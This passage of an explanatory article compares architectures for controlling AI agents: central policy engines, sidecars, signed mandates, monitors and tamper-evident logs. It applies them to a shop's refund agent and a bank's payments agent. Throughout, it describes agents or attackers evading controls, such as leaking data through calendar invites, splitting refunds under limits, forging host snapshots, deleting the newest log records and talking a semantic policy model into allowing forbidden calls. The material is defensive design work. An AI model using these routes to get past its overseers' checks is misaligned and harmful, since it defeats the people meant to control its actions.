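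A single decision point also makes it harder for an agent to reach a forbidden result by another route. Suppose a company requires approval for emails to outsiders, and an agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting whose invitation contains confidential details. Tallam would require approval for the permission "transmit information outside", which both actions need. This works only if somebody has recorded that calendar invitations need that permission, but they only have to do so once.

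Tallam timed a prototype of the engine with 32 rules. Decisions took a mean of 5 to 15 microseconds (millionths of a second), depending on the length of the delegation chain, and 99% took less than 20. Tallam claims "single-digit microseconds" in the abstract, but this holds for only three of the five chain lengths. A chain of four took less time than a chain of one, although it requires more work, so the small differences are probably noise.

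These times depend on running the engine beside the agent, either in the same process or in a sidecar. The sidecar is safer, and the total would still be about 0.1 milliseconds, based on AI Agent Assembly's figure for a local round trip. Carrying out the decision takes longer, since issuing a temporary credential takes tens of milliseconds.

The prototype simulated the agent and all four enforcement systems. It computed the correct permissions for 5,000 random delegation chains, which shows that the code follows Tallam's definitions but is little evidence of how the design would handle attacks on a real agent. Tallam calls testing the full design on a live agent benchmark the most important open problem. Another obstacle is that little agent software exposes the agent's plan to an outside engine, although most lets one interrupt a tool call. An engine attached only to tool calls can use the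 session's history, but it cannot reject a plan before the agent starts on it.

### When the decision point is the target

An attacker who took over the reasoning plane would control every decision, which Tallam calls catastrophic. The proposed safeguard is for auditors to rerun the recorded inputs through the rules and look for decisions that don't match. But the attacker could record false inputs that match the decisions. Evidence of the attack would then have to come from the enforcement points, which in this design sign their own records of what they did. For example, if the engine recorded an email as internal but the mail server recorded an outside address, an auditor could find the discrepancy.

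The log also needs protection from the engine. In Tallam's prototype, each record contains a hash of the record before it, so deleting one breaks the chain. Tallam deleted one record at random in each of 2,000 trials, and checking the chain detected 88.2% of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log, because no later record contains the last one's hash. An intruder hiding their actions would most want to delete the newest records, so the chain alone would probably detect a smaller share of real deletions. With periodic signed statements of the latest hash added, the prototype detected every deletion. The company has to keep those statements where the engine cannot replace them.

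Moving every decision to one engine can also remove a useful second check. A firewall that used to refuse certain connections under its own rules might now open them whenever the engine requests it. In Tallam's design, however, an action stops if an instruction conflicts with an enforcement system's own constraints. A company that adopts the design should therefore keep, at each enforcement point, a few fixed limits that the engine cannot override.

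### Who supplies the facts

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, from June 2026, divides the work similarly for a single agent. The program that runs the agent, called the "host", can request a decision at eight points: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call and each tool call, before the final output, and at shutdown. Monitors such as classifiers and data-loss scanners supply evidence, the policy engine returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate", and the host enforces the decision.

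Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service. The token is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. An engine with a record that the agent read the document can block the post.

The engine keeps no memory between requests, so this works only if the host lists the document in the snapshot it sends. A compromised host can leave the document out or skip the check altogether. Failing closed doesn't help in either case, because a well-formed false snapshot produces no error, and neither does a request that the host never sends. It does help when a field is missing. Microsoft's tutorial *Agent Control Specification* has readers point a setting at a missing field, and the engine correctly fails closed.

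Keeping the tool credentials at an enforcement point outside the host would deal with skipped checks. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* describes a partial version, which turns the same policy file into firewall rules that apply outside the agent's machine, so an agent that ignores its policy still cannot reach an unauthorised tool. This is a vendor's description of its own product. A firewall is also better suited to blocking a destination than to judging whether an agent may post there after reading a particular document.

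False snapshots are harder to prevent. The engine would have to get each fact from a source that the host cannot alter:

| Fact | Source outside the host |
|---|---|
| Tool, recipient and amount | The request itself, as it passes through a gateway |
| Identity of the user | A token signed by the login system |
| Files the agent has read | The file store's own log |
| Whether a person approved | An approval signed with that person's key |
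| What the user asked for | A copy of the request, sent by the application where the user typed it |

The agent's plan and its reasons come only from the agent. The engine can still use them to refuse an action, for example when the agent announces a plan that breaks a rule. It should never use them to permit one, because an attacker who controls the agent can write any plan they like.

### Sidecars and signed mandates

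Two designs from August 2026 assign the decisions differently. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) borrows from networks in which a central controller sets policy and simple switches apply it. Here, a control plane inside the company writes the policy and sends it to a sidecar beside each agent. The sidecar decides whether to allow, alter or deny each of its agent's requests, or refer it to a person, and enforces that decision. The control plane takes no part in individual decisions.

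"One decision point" therefore means one set of rules here, applied by many copies of the same engine. An attacker who compromises a sidecar controls one agent's checks, while one who compromises the control plane can rewrite the rules for every agent.

Each sidecar sends clear-cut requests to an engine with fixed rules and the others to a "semantic" engine, which uses an AI model to judge the context. As Tran and colleagues describe it, no request goes through both engines, so an attacker could try to get a forbidden request classified as one that needs judgement and then persuade the model to allow it. It would be safer to apply the fixed rules to every request and use the model only to refuse additional ones. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker might mislead the semantic engine with context supplied by the agent, so their design needs independent sources of facts as much as Microsoft's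 does.

*Mandato* keeps AI models out of the decision to allow a tool call. A person or company signs a mandate that lists the tools an agent may use, the limits on each, and an expiry date. A decision service checks every call against the mandate, and a small proxy in front of the tools enforces the result. The agent can pass on only a narrower mandate than its own, and any action that needs a person's confirmation still needs it after the mandate is passed on.

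| Design | Who decides | Who enforces | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five planes (Tallam) | One policy engine | Network, identity, endpoint and data systems | The action stops, or the system tries to undo it if it didn't wait for every plane |
| Agent Control Specification (Microsoft) | A policy engine, using the host's facts | The host | The engine denies on errors |
| Control plane with sidecars (Tran and colleagues) | Each agent's sidecar, under central rules | The same sidecar | Not specified |
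| *Mandato* | A decision service, under a signed mandate | A proxy in front of the tools | The call stops |

Tallam lets a company take low-risk actions before every enforcement system has responded. Emails and payments, which are hard to undo, should wait for all the relevant systems.

*Mandato* also stops calls when its list of withdrawn mandates is older than a set limit. PayPal's gateway is less strict and keeps using its last working rules through an outage. With a five-minute limit, an agent could use a withdrawn mandate for only about five minutes, but any longer interruption in the updates would stop all its work. The *Mandato* system is still being built, and neither *Mandato* nor Tran and colleagues report measurements, so only arguments support these two designs.

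### When to put parts on separate machines

A central decision doesn't settle how many processes or machines a company needs. In an October 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues suggest physically separating two parts if they need different credentials, levels of trust, scaling or pace of change. Otherwise the parts can share a location, provided that each part's responsibilities and the enforcement points remain distinct. Unnecessary separation adds overhead, since answering one question about a portfolio in their example system took 27 exchanges between parts.

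The monitor and the policy enforcer differ on all four counts and should run separately. The monitor reads untrusted text, needs no keys to the tools and may require graphics processors. The company will also probably replace the monitor's model more often than it rewrites the enforcer.

The decision point and the enforcement point might not differ at all. If one team runs both and all traffic passes through one gateway, they can share a process under the rule. If several teams run the systems where actions take effect, each team needs an enforcement point with its own credentials, and the decision point should run separately. In both cases the log needs separate credentials, because the enforcer must be able to add records but not delete them.

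Yu and colleagues built a trading assistant along these lines. A language model chooses each step, but a separate service checks every trade against the fund's limits, which the model cannot change. When a trade broke the limits, the system refused overrides from the portfolio manager and from the person who had submitted the trade, even though the submitter had the right to approve overrides. A separate compliance officer could approve the override. These tests show that software can enforce the boundaries. Yu and colleagues didn't compare them with other ways of dividing the work, and don't claim that they are better.

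### A small shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop with 20 employees, two of them developers, uses an agent to look up orders, answer customers and issue refunds. The agent runs in its own container and holds no keys. Its only network connection is to a gateway, which also relays its calls to the language model and can therefore record the whole session.

| Role | Process | Credentials | Model | Administrator | If it fails |
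|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and enforcement points | One gateway, outside the agent's container | Keys for orders, email and refunds | None, only fixed rules | Lead developer; the second developer approves changes | All the agent's work stops |
| Log | An outside storage service | The gateway can add records but not delete them | None | Owner | Refunds stop; other work continues and the gateway stores the records |
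| Monitor | A nightly job | Read-only access to the log | From a different developer than the agent's model | Lead developer | The agent continues and the job catches up later |
| Evaluator | A person's monthly review | Read-only access to the log | None | Support manager | The agent gets no new permissions |

The shop combines the decision and enforcement points because they use the same keys, handle the same traffic and have the same administrator. Splitting them would give the developers another service to patch without adding an independent safeguard. The gateway fails closed because a few hours of unanswered letters do less harm than unchecked refunds.

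The monitor runs at night because the shop has nobody to respond to alerts in the evening. Its model comes from another developer, which may reduce shared errors a little, but the shop should first check that it is accurate enough. The support manager reviews a random sample of sessions because she deals with the consequences of bad answers and didn't build the agent. If she skips a month, the agent can keep its permissions, but the shop has no new evidence for giving it more.

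A single decision point is especially useful for refunds. Suppose the shop requires approval for any payment that takes a customer's total for the month above £100. An agent could try to avoid the limit by issuing six £50 credits. The gateway adds up everything of value the customer receives, so the third credit, which would bring the total to £150, needs approval. If refunds and credits had separate enforcers that each counted only their own payments, the customer could receive £100 of each, or £200 in total, without approval.

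The gateway also needs a limit on total payments, because an attacker could use many customer accounts. With a limit of £500 a day, a hijacked agent could pay out £500 before the nightly check and another £500 before anyone reads the alert the next morning. The shop therefore has to be willing to lose about £1,000, or more if the monitor misses the attack. A lower limit or an immediate check on larger refunds would reduce the possible loss.

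### A bank's payments agent

Now suppose a bank's AI agent reads invoices from business customers and prepares payments to their suppliers. Bank employees handle the customers' requests and pass tasks to the agent. A wrong payment may be impossible to recover, and different departments already run the systems involved.

| Role | Process | Credentials | Model | Administrator | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
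| Decision point | Its own service, with spare copies | A key to sign decisions, but none to send payments | None, only fixed rules | Risk department | Payments wait |
| Enforcement points | One each at the payment system, customer database and mail server | Each has only its own system's key | None, only fixed limits | The team that runs each system | Actions at that point stop |
| Approver | An app on an employee's own device | The employee's personal key | None; a person decides | Identity team | No answer counts as a refusal |
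| Monitor | Its own service, on graphics processors | Read-only access, plus the power to pause a payment | From a different developer than the agent's model | Fraud department | Every payment needs a person's approval |
| Log | Write-once storage in a separate account | Each part can add records but not delete them | None | Security department | Payments stop |
| Evaluator | A separate test environment | Copies of records, with no access to live systems | Human labels, with other models as assistants | Validation team, independent of the builders | The bank releases no new version |

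The decision point needs information about the whole chain of authority. Suppose a customer has authorised payments of up to £20,000 to existing suppliers, the employee may submit payments of up to £10,000, and the task is to pay one supplier's invoice for £6,400. In Tallam's design, the agent has only the permissions shared by every link in the chain, so all it may do is pay that supplier £6,400. If a forged invoice names another account, the decision point refuses the payment. An attacker might instead get the agent to change the supplier's saved account details before paying. Tallam would therefore block dangerous combinations of steps, such as reading an account and then changing a payee.

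The risk department runs the decision point because it owns the rules and may change them weekly, while the payment system might change twice a year. The decision point signs the exact payee and amount, along with a number that works only once. The payment system checks the signature before sending money, so it rejects any request changed after approval. Calling the decision point over the network adds some milliseconds, which hardly matter for a supplier payment.

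For payments above £5,000, the payment system also requires an employee's signature, which it verifies itself. An intruder who controls the decision point can sign a false decision but cannot produce the employee's signature, because a different person controls that key. The intruder could still send many small payments, so the payment system can also cap the agent's total at £200,000 a day. Only the payments team can raise that cap.

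Tallam would require approval for every transfer, since the bank cannot easily reverse one. That would be safer if the approvers examined each request carefully, but hundreds of small requests a day might lead them to approve without reading. Requiring approval only above a threshold is a reasonable compromise, and the evaluator should test it. The approver must also be someone other than the employee who submitted the task, as with the trading assistant.

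The monitor runs live because fraud can become irreversible within minutes. It can pause a payment but cannot approve one, so fooling it does not get a payment past the other checks. If the monitor stops, the bank sends every payment to a person. This keeps urgent payments moving but creates more work.

### What each side would still object to

Supporters of full separation would point out that the shop's lead developer administers both the gateway and the monitor. Anyone who steals that account could raise the £500 refund limit, which is a setting in the gateway, and switch off the nightly check. This objection is sound. If the shop's payment provider offers its own refund limit, the owner could easily set that limit under a separate password. The owner could also take over the monitor's account.

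One objection to using a single decision point at the bank is that a mistaken rule would apply everywhere. If the risk department wrongly lists a fraudulent company as an approved supplier, the decision point will sign payments to it, and those under £5,000 need no approval. A second decision point with rules written by another team might catch the mistake. But people who write programs separately often make some of the same errors, and the two sets of rules would become inconsistent over time and block legitimate payments. The bank would probably gain more from a fraud monitor that uses payment patterns instead of the supplier list.

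Supporters of a single component would find the shop's gateway close to what they recommend, but they would dislike a monitor that checks refunds only after the money has gone. The shop could fix this without merging the two by having the gateway send large refund requests to the monitor and wait for the result before paying. The monitor would still have no keys.

They would object more strongly to the bank's design, which has many keys and several programs that must verify signatures correctly. A mistake at the mail server could leak customer data even if the payment system worked perfectly. They might put the decision point, the approval records and the log on one machine, isolated from each other by hardware, as Omega does with its layers. The bank would then have fewer machines and connections to secure, but its departments would have to agree on who controls the machine. It would still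 need enforcement points at its payment system, database and mail server, because the agent's actions take effect there.
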